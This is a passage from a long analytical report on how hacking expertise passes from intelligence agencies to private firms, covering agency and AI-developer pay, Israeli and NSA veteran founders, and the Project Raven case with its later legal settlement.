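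Even a small pool might make a difference. If the true figure is 130, spread over hundreds of security companies and contractors, most employers have nobody with current knowledge, and one that hired twenty recent leavers would have a large share of the total. Israel may supply more such people than the United States does. About 1,250 people leave Unit 8200 each year, by Cordey's figures. If one in ten is a hacker, which is another guess, the same three-year half-life gives about 540 people with current knowledge, and reserve duty keeps many of them more up to date than the half-life implies.

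### What the agencies pay and what AI developers offer

In 2018 the Post reported that cybersecurity jobs in industry could pay $200,000 or more, so fairly junior people in industry could earn more than the NSA's top officials. AI developers now advertise jobs that pay well above that.

An NSA job advertised on USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site, pays $87,362 to $153,082, and a certificate in exploitation analysis counts towards the required experience. Another NSA listing for cyber staff, which also covers senior posts, goes up to $192,764. Salaries in the general federal pay table for the Washington and Baltimore area, published by OPM, the government's personnel office, stop at $197,200 in 2026. That limit may stay the same in 2027, because the president's pay plan for that year contains no general rise, according to My Federal Retirement (2026).

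OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* listing offers $198,000 to $320,000 plus shares, so its lowest salary is $800 above that federal ceiling. The person hired helps assess how much OpenAI's models increase people's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* listing offers $347,000 to $490,000 plus shares for someone with at least seven years' experience breaking into systems.

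Anthropic's salary ranges start at $320,000. *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), a job finding ways to abuse the company's products before criminals do, pays up to $405,000. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, which involves studying what AI models can do in attack and defence, pays up to $850,000, more than four times the top of the NSA's senior range.

These are advertised ranges, and few applicants will get the top figure. A government job also comes with a pension and with work that is illegal anywhere else. Some agency hackers may not qualify for the private jobs. Anthropic's minimum requirements for the Safeguards job include a public body of work, such as blog posts or published reports of software flaws, and an operator who has spent ten years at Fort Meade may have none. Employers don't ask for experience at an intelligence agency in any of the four listings.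 The pay gives agency hackers a strong reason to apply, but it is not evidence of how many have moved.

Cyber leaders in the armed forces, which supply some of the NSA's staff, have conceded that the military will never match private pay, according to Lawrence (2026) in *The Pentagon’s new cyber mastery incentive model promised a ‘new era.’* In October 2026 the Pentagon began tying bonuses for military hackers more closely to certified skill. Under the Army's plans, soldiers at the basic level would lose up to $1,000 a month, while a small group at the top would gain up to $3,500, according to a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle, *US Hackers Face $1,000 Monthly Pay Cut in Controversial Plan* (2026).

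After complaints from the ranks, the Pentagon let those facing pay cuts keep whichever payment is higher until the end of September 2027 (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*). Moving money to top experts makes sense if a few people do most of the difficult work. But the military trains its own experts, so it loses potential ones when beginners leave over pay cuts.

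### Contractors and the 2026 reunion

Some people who resign from the NSA continue to work at Fort Meade for a contractor. They keep their security clearance and swap their blue government badge for a contractor's green one. A former official described this "blue/green split" to The Record. In 2018 the NSA's deputy director, George Barnes, told the Post that skilled staff had always left, particularly for contractors that support the agency's work.

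Attrition figures include people who resign and then work on classified programmes as contractors, but their knowledge stays inside those programmes. It also stays current, because they still see classified work. A contractor who joins an AI developer five years after resigning from the NSA may therefore know far more about current methods than someone who resigned on the same day and went straight to a bank.

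Contractors can't do everything they did as employees, because the government reserves some work for its own staff. The NSA invited TAO's alumni to Fort Meade in late August 2026, hoping that this reserved work would tempt some of them back. The visit included a tour of the unit's new building and a recruitment pitch from the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, who himself returned to the agency in 2026 to take that job. According to his NSA biography, he had been technical director of TAO's requirements and targeting office and later chief of the whole unit.

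The NSA gathered the alumni through an invitation-only group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, which hundreds of former hackers, developers and analysts joined. One member, a former TAO hacker, said the chat had more than 250 people, perhaps ten of whom would understand a given reference to an old operation. If that is typical, even TAO's veterans know only parts of what the unit did. The Record published its article before the reunion, so it has no figures for how many people attended or rejoined the agency.

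Rehiring a veteran would save the NSA time and money. It would shorten certification, which takes a year or more, and security screening, which has traditionally been stricter for TAO than for other NSA staff. According to The Cipher Brief, the NSA's development programmes for engineers and analysts last up to three years, and the Army spends as much as half a million dollars to train one hacker.

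Some of what operators learn for certification must be specific to the agency, such as its tools and rules, so a company that hires an operator is paying for someone who spent part of their training learning equipment the company does not have. How large a part is unclear, because the former member who expected to recertify in less than a year did not say how much less. If veterans needed only a month, most of what the certification covers would be skill that people keep, whereas nine months would mean that most of it was either specific to the NSA or out of date by the time they returned.

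That former member did not intend to go back, but expected to hear from the agency because it was "hurting". In September 2026, a former official told The Washington Post that the NSA was begging people to return, especially leaders (relayed in Francis, 2026, *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*). The agency needed chiefs for five new "mission centers" that were replacing its existing directorates. The reorganisation is fast, and officials said the NSA's leaders expect it to "break things" (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). Former employees interviewed in 2018 complained about the previous reorganisation, so this one may drive some people out while the NSA tries to win others back.

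The NSA was recruiting again by November 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026). In under four years, it had carried out one of its largest hiring surges in three decades, cut about 2,000 people, and resumed hiring.

### Whether departures help or harm defence

In Defense One, Rosenfield argues that the country gains when people leave the NSA. Private companies own as much as 85% of the critical infrastructure that depends on computers, and the NSA has no authority over it. Former staff who know how foreign hackers work can protect it from the inside. Rosenfield also expects more people to join the NSA if they can have a good career afterwards, including some who would never sign up for thirty years. To show that companies can now do serious defensive work, he cites the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, in which attackers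 tampered with updates to widely used software. The security company FireEye discovered the intrusion and alerted the NSA. This is good evidence of private skill, but Rosenfield does not show that the skill came from the NSA.

The NSA may lose capacity it cannot quickly rebuild when experienced staff leave. In 2018 a senior intelligence official told The Washington Post that the agency was filling its vacancies, but mostly with people who had less experience than those who had left. A former official said that some groups had lost almost half their staff and that, as a result, the NSA had cut or slowed projects to improve intelligence collection.

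The size of the loss depends on the same uncertain numbers as the table. If 160 people leave TAO each year and each replacement takes three years to train, trainees fill about 480 posts at any time, nearly a quarter of a unit of 2,000. If 30 leave each year, trainees fill about 90. A unit of that size could probably manage with 90 trainees, but 480 would be a serious handicap because one mistake inside a foreign network can expose an operation.

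Such losses can narrow the skill gap between the NSA and private firms, because a bank gains an experienced hacker while the NSA has to rely on a beginner. They add much less to what firms know about targets because, as Rosenfield points out, companies cannot legally break into foreign hackers' networks to study them.

The NSA's loss may also be temporary. Daniel Ennis, who ran its threat operations centre and retired in 2015 after 33 years, told the Post that the agency "always recovers". If he is right, the NSA falls behind only until it has trained its recruits, though the bank may keep the veteran it hired for much longer.

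## Security companies founded by agency veterans

Most people who leave an intelligence agency drop out of public view, but those who start companies advertise their backgrounds to customers, and newspapers report what buyers paid for their firms. Most of the figures on these founders come from Israel. In March 2025, the week Google announced a $32 billion purchase of the Israeli cloud-security company Wiz, the news site CTech reported on a new study of such founders and took its results as support for the reputation of Israel's Unit 8200 as the "Ivy League" of cybersecurity.

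### The Ibex study

Ibex Investors, a venture capital fund, studied nearly 200 Israeli cybersecurity companies sold over the previous 15 years. Nearly half of the founders whose companies sold for over $100 million in the last decade had served in Unit 8200, according to CTech's *From Unit 8200 to Wiz's $32B exit*. Companies led by the unit's veterans sold for an average of $317 million and a median of $200 million, so some very large deals must have pulled the average up.

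Half is a striking share for one military unit, but it doesn't show that serving there helped founders succeed. Showing that would also require knowing how many veterans started security companies that failed. If veterans start half of all Israeli security companies, they will make up about half of the successful founders even if their service made no difference. Ibex studied only companies that were acquired, so its sample has no outright failures for comparison.

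Ibex's sample also leaves out companies that went public. Ynet's *IDF's Unit 8200 is Silicon Valley's new talent pool*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, counts at least five companies started by 8200 veterans that trade on American stock exchanges, together worth about $160 billion. Ibex may therefore have understated how well the veterans have done.

CTech gives no average sale price for companies without 8200 veterans to compare with the $317 million average. It reports that companies with two founders sold for $367 million on average and those with three for $387 million. If all these averages cover the same set of deals, companies led by 8200 veterans sold for less on average than companies with two or three founders. More than 90% of the chief executives who sold a company for over $100 million had a degree from an Israeli university, so a degree was much more common among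 them than service in the unit was among founders.

Ibex's business is choosing start-ups to invest in, and one of its partners told CTech it was great to have data that backed up investors' gut feelings. That is a reason to want the full figures, but not to think the published ones are wrong.

Even if service helped, the founders' hacking knowledge was probably old by the time they sold their companies. The chief executives who sold for over $100 million were 38 on average. A conscript who left Unit 8200 at 25 would have been out for 13 years by that age. If knowledge of hacking methods has a three-year half-life, about a twentieth of what they knew would still be current, or somewhat more if they did reserve duty. Over 70% of the chief executives had also worked in technical jobs, mostly software development, before starting their companies, and could have learned a lot there.

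### Stanford's figures on founders

Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford, collects data on the founders of unicorns, which are start-ups that investors value at over $1 billion. Unlike Ibex, he has a comparison group. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *This School's Alumni Have Created More Than 200 Billion-Dollar Companies* reports that 47 of 2,791 founders of American unicorns (1.7%) had worked for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), compared with 12 of 2,220 founders (0.54%) of randomly chosen American start-ups with venture capital. The ratio of these shares, 3.1, was the highest of the ten government, military and nonprofit organisations in the analysis. The ratio was 1.7 for the US Air Force and 0.3 for the US Navy.

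With only 12 people in the comparison group, the true ratio could be quite different. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.9, and it should be wider because founders of the same company often served together and so are not independent cases. But the lower end of the standard interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

It is less clear that the army deserves the credit. Nearly all Israelis with technical talent serve in it, so IDF service may show little more than that a founder is Israeli. Israeli universities also score highly. In CTech's *Israel's universities produce unicorn founders at one of the highest rates*, which covers a later version of the data, graduates of Ben-Gurion University were 6.6 times as likely to become unicorn founders as venture-backed founders in general. The army was again significantly overrepresented, but OpenAI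 had the highest score of any employer, nearly 15. A company becomes a unicorn when investors value it at a billion dollars, and investors have been eager to fund anyone who worked at OpenAI.

The American data may also leave out Israeli companies that failed early. SecurityWeek found that Israeli security start-ups usually raise their first money at home and move to the United States when they are ready to expand, when they are already fairly low-risk investments. If so, many weak Israeli companies never move, and those that do will look unusually good compared with American start-ups, which include weak companies too. Strebulaev himself warns that the data are purely descriptive (Stanford GSB, 2021).

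### The Talpiot programme

Strebulaev has also studied Talpiot, an elite Israeli military programme, with Omer Doron, who graduated from it. Globes published the results in April 2026 in *Study: IDF Talpiot program excels in producing entrepreneurs*. About a quarter of Talpiot graduates had started companies, and about 3% had founded a unicorn, five times the rate for Stanford's MBA programme. Talpiot graduates founded about a tenth of all Israeli unicorns.

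Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Kela*, an announcement by an investor in a company with a Talpiot founder, puts the programme's intake at 25 to 60 cadets a year. Over forty years, that would produce 1,000 to 2,400 graduates, and 3% of them is 30 to 72 people. Three of those people founded Wiz together, so there are fewer separate successes than successful graduates. Still, so small a group would be very unlikely to start a tenth of a country's unicorns by luck.

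Doron and Strebulaev had data on graduates going back about 50 years, which is better evidence than a list of famous names. But Stanford's MBA students are a poor comparison group, because Talpiot picks teenagers and sends them to study physics, mathematics or computer science, while many of Stanford's business students never meant to start a technology company. Comparing Talpiot graduates with the candidates it turned down at the last stage would be more useful.

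Talpiot, which the Defence Ministry set up after the 1973 war to improve military research and development, also doesn't train people mainly to hack. Its graduates have founded companies in transport and quantum computing as well as security, and about 9% of them are professors at leading universities. An early education in hacking can't explain all of these careers, but exceptional ability at 17, followed by a good science degree, might explain most of them.

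News outlets freely credit Wiz's success to different parts of the military. Assaf Rappaport, its chief executive, went through Talpiot and then served in Unit 81, a smaller and more secretive technology unit. CTech's article on the Ibex study presents the sale of Wiz as a success for Units 8200 and 81, while Globes credits Talpiot. Rappaport left the army in 2010, founded the security company Adallom, and sold it to Microsoft for $320 million before starting Wiz in 2020. Wiz's investors may have cared more about Adallom than about his military service.

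### Selection, training and contacts

The army picks able technical recruits, trains them, and introduces them to each other and to people who will later fund them. If selection accounts for most of the founders' success, the agencies have added little to what private experts know.

Selection is strict. According to Cordey, Unit 8200 usually takes only candidates at or above the 89th percentile on the army's psychometric test. A former commander of Unit 81 said that about 10,000 recruits a year meet the initial criteria, but only several hundred end up in that unit and others like it. Unit 81's examiners gave candidates a hard problem and watched how they approached it. Any computer code the examiners used was in a language the candidate didn't know.

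The commander was speaking to Shulman (2021), whose report *Unit 81* covers what the unit's veterans did next. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist had traced about 100 people who served there between 2003 and 2010 and later founded 50 companies. Shulman says even MIT graduates can't match this rate, but military censorship forbids publishing how many people left the unit, so outsiders can't calculate it. Cordey cites an estimate of about 1,000 soldiers in the unit. If each serves five years, about 1,600 would have left over eight years, and the 100 founders would be about 6% of them. The unit may have been smaller then, in which case the rate was higher.

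Shulman's list of the companies is more informative than the rate. Only 12 of the 41 companies sell cybersecurity, according to the list's descriptions. The rest include a maker of blood tests, a travel-booking service and an app for printing photographs. Twelve is still a lot for one industry, so the army probably steered some people into it. But the founder of a photo-printing company has little use for hacking skills, and that company is as much a part of the unit's record as the security firms are.

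Veterans disagree about how much the army taught them. Lior Div, a co-founder of the security company Cybereason, told SecurityWeek that six months of training in Unit 8200 covered what a university teaches in four years. Tal Slobodkin, who commanded more than 50 soldiers in Unit 81, remembered 18-year-olds who had taught themselves and knew more than their instructors. Rappaport had not been interested in computers before joining the army, so the unit, or the contacts made there, changed the direction of Rappaport's career.

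Economists have measured this kind of effect in the US Army, where recruits must score above a cutoff on a test to qualify for a given job. In *Path Dependence in the Labor Market* (2025), Bruhn, Fabian and colleagues used Army personnel records and more than twenty years of tax data to compare equally able recruits just above and just below 35 cutoffs. People who entered a typical Army job because they passed a cutoff were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the same or a closely related occupation up to 20 years later. The effect was 12 percentage points when only jobs outside the Army were counted.

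A first job in the military can therefore shape a career even when selection plays no part. The effect on pay was less certain. Passing the cutoff linked to computing and electronics raised earnings by about $11,600 a year, but the standard error was about $7,600, so the true effect could be zero. A second model, which grouped similar jobs, found substantially higher earnings from computing and electronics jobs than from not joining the Army. The study covers people who barely qualified for ordinary Army jobs, a group far less selected than the top tenth of Israeli conscripts. It makes it more likely that Unit 8200 turns able people into security specialists, but because it measures occupations and pay rather than hacking skill, it is little evidence of how good they become.

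Some founders may have learned part of what they know from university lecturers rather than in the army. Baram and Ben-Israel argue in *The academic reserve* that scholars have paid too much attention to skills learned during service. They point to a programme that sends chosen school-leavers to university before a longer period in the army.

Contacts are easier to trace, because people name their colleagues and investors. Rappaport's first employee at Adallom was Yevgeny Dibrov, another Unit 81 veteran. Dibrov later founded Armis and hired more veterans. One of them left to start Medigate, which protects hospital equipment. Rappaport invested in Armis, and Dibrov invested in Wiz. According to Globes' *Israel's new cyber generation comes of age*, Dan Amiga, who had served in the same unit as Rappaport, and Dibrov both invested in Axis Security, which HP bought for $1 billion. People in this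 circle get early money and trusted staff that an equally good programmer from outside would have to look for.

Unit 8200's name is valuable in itself. Pavel Gurvich, a Unit 81 veteran who co-founded the security company Guardicore, told Shulman that foreign investors often ask whether he served in Unit 8200 and that it is simpler to say yes. Some of the "8200 veterans" in investors' records may therefore never have served there. Gadi Evron, who did serve there and now runs a start-up, jokes with investors about having gone ten minutes without mentioning 8200. If investors pay extra for the name, a high valuation partly reflects the unit's reputation. Founders can succeed without the name, though. The founders of SentinelOne, a well-known security company, did not serve in Unit 8200 and are proud of it, according to the book chapter *Unit 8200*.

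Even comparing people just above and just below Unit 8200's admission cutoff could not separate the effects of training and contacts, because everyone admitted gets both. Researchers might separate them by comparing veterans who raised money from other veterans with those who never did. Until someone does this, the unit's selection of recruits seems the best explanation for how many companies veterans start, since they succeed in so many unrelated businesses. Contacts probably help most with raising money and hiring. Training best explains why so many veterans chose security, and of the three factors, only training would transfer an agency's knowledge to the private sector.

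### What NSA veterans took with them

American founders tend to be older and fewer, and some have described in more detail what they learned at the NSA. Oren Falkowitz, Blake Darche and Phil Syme sat next to each other there before they founded Area 1 Security in 2013. Falkowitz said in *Can three ex-NSA snoops stop the worst hacks before they start?* (Hackett, 2014) that he had helped conduct attacks for foreign intelligence. By 2009 the three had noticed how much attackers depended on tricking people, usually with an email, and how cheap it had become to store and search vast amounts of web data.

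They built a product on those two observations. Area 1 tried to stop harmful emails from arriving instead of examining the software they carried. The importance of such emails was already public knowledge, since a 2012 study by the security company Trend Micro had traced more than nine in ten targeted intrusions to them. Falkowitz could add the attacker's view that an organisation is crippled when it can no longer trick people this way. A defender who sees only the emails could guess that but would find it hard to know. Falkowitz would not explain to Hackett how the product worked, so it is impossible to tell how much of the design came from the NSA.

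Other founders left with technology that the agency had made public or allowed them to use. Will Ackerly spent eight years at the NSA and helped develop a format that keeps data encrypted wherever it goes, the Press Herald reported. Ackerly patented it in 2011 while still employed there, and left the next year to found Virtru, which uses it to encrypt email. Other NSA staff wrote Accumulo, a database that the agency released as open-source software in 2011. Several of them left to found Sqrrl, which sold a product built on Accumulo.

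The NSA can also declassify work for a particular company. Enveil's founder got permission through an official technology transfer programme, according to the Associated Press (2017), and now sells encryption. The brothers behind Onyara, one from the CIA and one from the NSA, built it around data-handling software that had been freely available since the autumn of 2014. They left their agencies in March 2015, signed a customer after four days and sold the company five months later for $40 million. Outsiders could have downloaded the software too, but people who had already worked with it could start selling straight away.

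These are real, lawful transfers of tools, but the tools store, sort and encrypt data rather than break into systems. They show that the NSA was good at handling enormous amounts of information, which private companies also need to do, but they don't show how good its implants were.

Morta Security drew on the NSA's people more than its software. Raj Shah, a former Air Force pilot and management consultant, founded the company with two NSA engineers to protect large networks. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, soon bought it. Such a purchase also brings in the engineers, whose knowledge can spread through a company with far more customers than Morta had.

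DataTribe, an investment firm near the NSA's headquarters, launched in 2016 with a plan to license technology from government laboratories and intelligence agencies and build start-ups around it, according to Reuters' *This Incubator Is Looking to the Government for Cybersecurity Expertise* (2016). The firm gave founders up to $1.5 million, typically for a quarter of the company. One of its first investments was Dragos, a company of former NSA intelligence officers that protects the control systems of power grids and other infrastructure.

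Founders are a small share of the people who leave the NSA. Mike Janke, a co-founder of DataTribe, told the Associated Press that the banks JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley hire more people from the agency in a month than DataTribe does in a year. These hires don't appear in lists of founders or records of company sales, but their work may be at least as useful to defence.

Britain is harder to assess. SecurityWeek suggests that retired GCHQ officers might become consultants but rarely bring new ideas, and it gives no figures. It also says that retired NSA staff tend to join the boards of large corporations instead of starting companies. But NSA veterans founded Area 1, Sqrrl and Virtru, so its account of GCHQ may be incomplete too.

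### Selling defence and selling intrusion

A bank that buys a product like Area 1's receives fewer dangerous emails but does not learn how to write them. Even if the founders had brought the NSA's best methods with them, most of that knowledge would stay with the company's engineers. Companies that sell training pass on more of what they know. Roy Zur, a veteran of Unit 8200, developed a cyber education company, Cybint, in Israel and Singapore, according to NUS Middle East Institute's *From Unit 8200 to Cybersecurity Training*. Cybint's students can take what they learn to any employer.

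Many defensive companies use what their founders learned as attackers. Boris Vaynberg, co-founder of the security company Solebit, told SecurityWeek that people in Unit 8200 constantly practise breaking into networks, so they understand hackers' techniques from having used them. The founders of Minerva Labs, another security company, instead served in a unit that builds defences for the army. One of them had worked on 20 to 30 security products there, for an organisation larger than any company in Israel.

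Companies that sell intrusion tools, such as Azimuth, Linchpin Labs and NSO Group, face a stricter test than defensive companies because a customer can try an exploit on an up-to-date phone and see whether it works. A year without a known break-in may mean that a defensive product worked, that nobody attacked, or that someone got in unnoticed. A defensive company can therefore do well with good salespeople and an average product, so its price is weaker evidence of its engineers' hacking skill than a working exploit would be.

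The sale of a defensive company does show that a team could build something and sell it. Israeli veterans often move as a team. About 95% of Solebit's research and development staff had served in army technology units, and Shulman describes officers hiring the soldiers they used to command. Many veterans of Unit 81 leave in their late twenties, having run teams of several dozen people. So private firms do gain some of an agency's organisation, but it is the part that develops products to a deadline. The people who choose targets, run covert servers and interpret stolen documents would have little to do at a company that protects cloud storage.

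A company's success is weakest as evidence that its founders brought knowledge of an agency's targets and past results. Falkowitz could bring a general sense of what hurts attackers, but not a list of networks the NSA had entered. Security companies gather some knowledge of this kind themselves from the victims of attacks, and a firm that investigates thousands of break-ins learns which methods work on real networks. Dave DeWalt, a former chairman of FireEye, told the Associated Press that he had responded to 5,532 American breaches while working in the private sector.

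## Project Raven and the law on working for foreign governments

For about ten years, the United Arab Emirates paid former US intelligence staff to help it break into phones and computers, first through an American contractor and then through an Emirati company. The operation, known as Project Raven, is a test of whether a government without a strong hacking agency can gain the same capability by hiring former staff from another country's agencies. Three of its managers later swore to a detailed account of it.

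Their account is part of a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021). It omits the companies' names, but in the Associated Press' *3 former U.S. officials charged in UAE hacking scheme* (2021), Lori Stroud, a former NSA employee who worked with the three men, identified the contractor as CyberPoint and the Emirati company as DarkMatter. DarkMatter's founder, Faisal al-Bannai, told the Associated Press in 2018 that the company did no hacking, but he acknowledged that it had close business ties to the Emirati government and had hired former CIA and NSA analysts.

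### A team changes employer

CyberPoint began working for an Emirati government agency around 2009, with the US State Department's approval. American law treats some help with hacking as a defence service, the same category as training a foreign army, and anyone who provides it needs that approval. Under a contract codenamed Raven, CyberPoint trained the agency's staff and supported their operations. The last approved agreement, from 2014, barred everyone involved from targeting Americans and required a US agency to clear any presentation on codebreaking or hacking in advance. Many members of the Raven team had worked in US intelligence. The team worked in secure facilities, separately from the CyberPoint employees who helped the Emirates with defensive work.

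Around the end of 2015, the Emirati government moved the contract to DarkMatter. According to the sworn statement, DarkMatter lacked the expertise to run hacking operations and made up for this partly by offering Raven's managers more money. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke were among those who accepted. Adams made at least $600,000 after federal income tax in two years there. The NSA's advertised pay for cyber staff, even in senior posts, is still under $200,000 a year before tax.

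The Packet Storm headline *DOJ fines NSA hackers who assisted UAE in attacks on dissidents* is wrong about at least one of the three men, Gericke, who had served in the US military but never in US intelligence. Baier had worked for an intelligence agency, which a former colleague told the Associated Press was the NSA, and Adams had done intelligence work in the armed forces.

CyberPoint warned all three that they would need their own licence at DarkMatter, but they never applied for one. In January and February 2016, employees of the two companies worked side by side, and DarkMatter's managers got CyberPoint's staff to reveal details of their licensed work despite the staff's protests. The new team kept the old building, terminals and computer infrastructure.

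The people who joined DarkMatter in January 2016 took over an operation that had served the same government for about six years. The case is therefore better evidence that a working hacking unit can carry on under a new employer than of how quickly veterans could build one from nothing.

### How the Americans and Emiratis divided the work

DarkMatter put its foreign employees in a group called Cyber Intelligence-Operations, which shared a building with Emiratis from the government's agency. The agency approved the targets and gave orders to Baier, who reported to its leaders. Adams briefed those leaders on the operations. Gericke supervised operations and later the development of tools. The group broke into devices and accounts, collected the data and passed it to the Emirati agencies for further analysis.

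Project Raven gave the veterans unusually favourable conditions. The Emirates provided the targets, analysts and government permission that private employers usually lack, so the veterans only had to do the hacking and manage it.

The group obtained data from thousands of targets around the world, including individuals, companies and governments. It sometimes broke into the accounts of relatives, employees or associates to reach a well-protected person. The sworn statement names none of the targets, but Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* describes Raven as a unit that helped the Emirates spy on their enemies, and Packet Storm lists human rights activists, politicians and dissidents among the people the unit watched. Stroud said she quit because she saw DarkMatter hacking US citizens, which the 2014 agreement had forbidden CyberPoint to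 do.

### Karma: what the team bought and what it built

In February 2016 the managers heard about a "zero-click" exploit that an American company had developed. It worked through a phone maker's messaging service and needed no action by the phone's owner. DarkMatter bought it in May for about $750,000.

As delivered, the exploit was a poor tool for spying. It triggered a visible notification on the victim's phone, and it gave access to the phone but did not collect anything. It also had no anonymous means of delivery, so the victim or the phone maker might have traced the attack to the sender.

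The group modified the exploit and built a system around it, known as Karma, that could reach tens of millions of phones. They wrote some of its implants and bought others. They routed attacks through proxy servers and a commercial anonymisation service, set up hidden routes for extracting data, and gave operators a graphical control panel called Karmageddon.

In September 2016 the phone maker updated its operating system, and the exploit stopped working on phones with the update. That month Baier contacted a second American company, and in October DarkMatter paid the company more than $1.3 million for a new exploit, other tools and maintenance. The resulting system, Karma 2, succeeded in 90 to 95% of the attacks the group used it for, until another update in August 2017 made it much less effective.

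The first exploit worked on fully updated phones for about four months, counting from the month of purchase, and the second for about ten. Together they cost over $2 million. The three managers made a total of at least $1.685 million from DarkMatter after federal tax, over periods of two to four years, so the company may well have spent more on the two exploits than on the managers.

The veterans did not bring the exploits with them, and when the first one failed, they bought another instead of writing one. They may have lacked the skill to find such flaws, or buying may have been faster. But they knew how to turn an exploit into something a spy agency could use every day. A buyer with $750,000 but no such team would have ended up with a program that alerted its victims.

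The group's other methods were much cheaper. They sent emails with malicious attachments, used password-guessing programs, and opened hundreds of online accounts under false or stolen identities. They paid for many of their servers in virtual currency such as Bitcoin, which they first passed through "tumblers", services that mix payments to hide their source. Both NSA veterans and capable criminals would know how to do all of this.

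### How much of it came from US agencies

DarkMatter's work changed soon after the veterans arrived, which suggests that they made a difference. Prosecutors and defendants agreed that it could not run hacking operations before it hired CyberPoint's people, and afterwards it ran thousands. But it acquired their building, computers and customer at the same time, so it is unclear from this case how much of the change came from what the people knew and how much from what they had already set up.

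Gericke's role makes it even harder to credit the agencies. He worked directly on turning both exploits into usable systems, although he had never served in US intelligence. He could have learned the work from colleagues during his about three years at CyberPoint, which would mean that agency methods had spread to someone outside the agencies, or he could have learned it elsewhere. The sworn statement does not trace any method to the NSA or another agency.

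Karma 2's success rate measures how often an exploit broke into a phone, which depended largely on the company that sold the exploit, so it doesn't show how good the team was by the NSA's standards either. Comparing the team with an agency would also require knowing how long the implants went unnoticed and how useful the stolen data was, and there are no public figures for these.

It is also unclear how much the Emiratis learned. CyberPoint had been training the agency's staff since around 2009, yet in 2016 the government still wanted foreigners to run its operations. The training may not have been enough, or contractors may just have been convenient. The Emirates had acquired the capability themselves only if their own staff could have carried on without the foreigners.

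Raven is strong evidence that a team can carry over its way of organising work when the whole team moves together and a government supplies whatever else it needs. It is weaker evidence that classified methods moved, since nearly everything in the sworn statement has a public equivalent. A single case also can't show how many other teams exist.

### The 2021 settlement

In September 2021 prosecutors charged the three men with two counts of conspiracy, one to break export law and one to commit computer fraud and use stolen login details. They filed the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2021), a charging document that does not need a grand jury.

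The case did not go to trial. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, the amounts they admitted to making. They also had to give up their Emirati jobs, cooperate with the FBI, and get approval before taking any job that involved hacking. They promised never to seek a U.S. security clearance again or work for the Emirates' security agencies or the companies that hack for them.

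The deferred prosecution agreement ran until 14 September 2024, and prosecutors could extend it by up to a year. If the men complied, prosecutors had to ask the court to dismiss the charges permanently. The men admitted the facts under oath, but they did not plead guilty and no court convicted them.

The sworn statement is still good evidence, because the men accepted facts that could have convicted them. But nobody cross-examined a witness, and the two sides described the statement as the minimum needed to support the charges. They also agreed that each man might not have known all the facts at the time.

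A judge also never had to rule on whether export law covered Karma. In August 2019, about three years after the group first used Karma, the State Department's licensing office decided that it did. The law firm Jenner & Block's commentary *FARA Unit Enters Landmark DPAs to Resolve Lobbyists’ FARA Violations* calls deferred prosecution agreements "exceedingly rare" in national security cases and suggests that the government may consider them when it is unsure of winning. In this case, prosecutors could at least cite CyberPoint's warnings, which would have made it hard for the men to claim that they didn't know the rules.

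Earlier in 2021 the CIA had written to its former officers about a "detrimental trend" of foreign governments hiring them to build up their own spying. The letter, as the Associated Press reported it, mentions an increase in disclosures of sensitive information but gives no numbers.

### The bans in the current law

The charges did not depend on anyone's past in intelligence, since an American hacker who had never worked for the government would have needed the same licence. From 2014 to 2022, former intelligence staff only had to report work for a foreign government, and only for two years after leaving, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Government Employment by Armed Services Retirees* (2023). In *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*, the Federation of American Scientists said it could not tell from public records whether a particular incident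 had led Congress to adopt that rule.

In March 2022, six months after the settlement, Congress replaced the earlier rule with a ban, now section 3073a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It applies to people who have held a "covered intelligence position", meaning a post that the head of an intelligence agency has listed because it gives access to sensitive sources or methods. The ban covers contractors and military personnel assigned to an agency as well as the agency's own employees.

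People who have held such a post may never do work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria that relates to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security. For 30 months after leaving the post, they may not do such work for any other foreign government. Both bans also cover companies that a foreign government controls or finances "in whole or in major part". The table shows how these rules apply to someone who has recently left a covered post.

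| New job | Position under section 3073a |
|---|---|
| Hacking for Russia, 20 years after leaving | Banned without a waiver |
| Hacking for the Emirates, one year after leaving | Banned without a waiver |
| Hacking for the Emirates, three years after leaving | Allowed, but the person must report it every year |
| Hacking for a company that the Emirates mostly finance | Same as working for the Emirates |
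| Protecting a foreign bank that no government controls or finances | Not covered |

An American may need an export licence even for a job that section 3073a allows. The duty to report has no end date. Breaking a ban or deliberately failing to report can bring up to five years in prison, and wilfully breaching export law can bring up to 20.

The law's reach depends largely on which posts the agencies choose to cover. In March 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, released guidance for them in Intelligence Community Directive 712, *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*. The directive tells agency heads to consider whether a post requires a Top Secret clearance, whether it gives access to specially restricted programmes, and how long that access lasts. By those criteria, a TAO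 operator's post looks like an obvious candidate.

But agencies can interpret the criteria narrowly. The US energy department's intelligence office covers only senior executives, other senior-level staff, directors of field offices and senior counterintelligence officers, according to the Department of Energy's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees* (2026). A technical expert below that level could start working for a foreign government the day after leaving without breaking section 3073a. If the NSA covered only similar positions, the bans would miss most of its hackers.

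### Waivers, and how the law would have treated Raven

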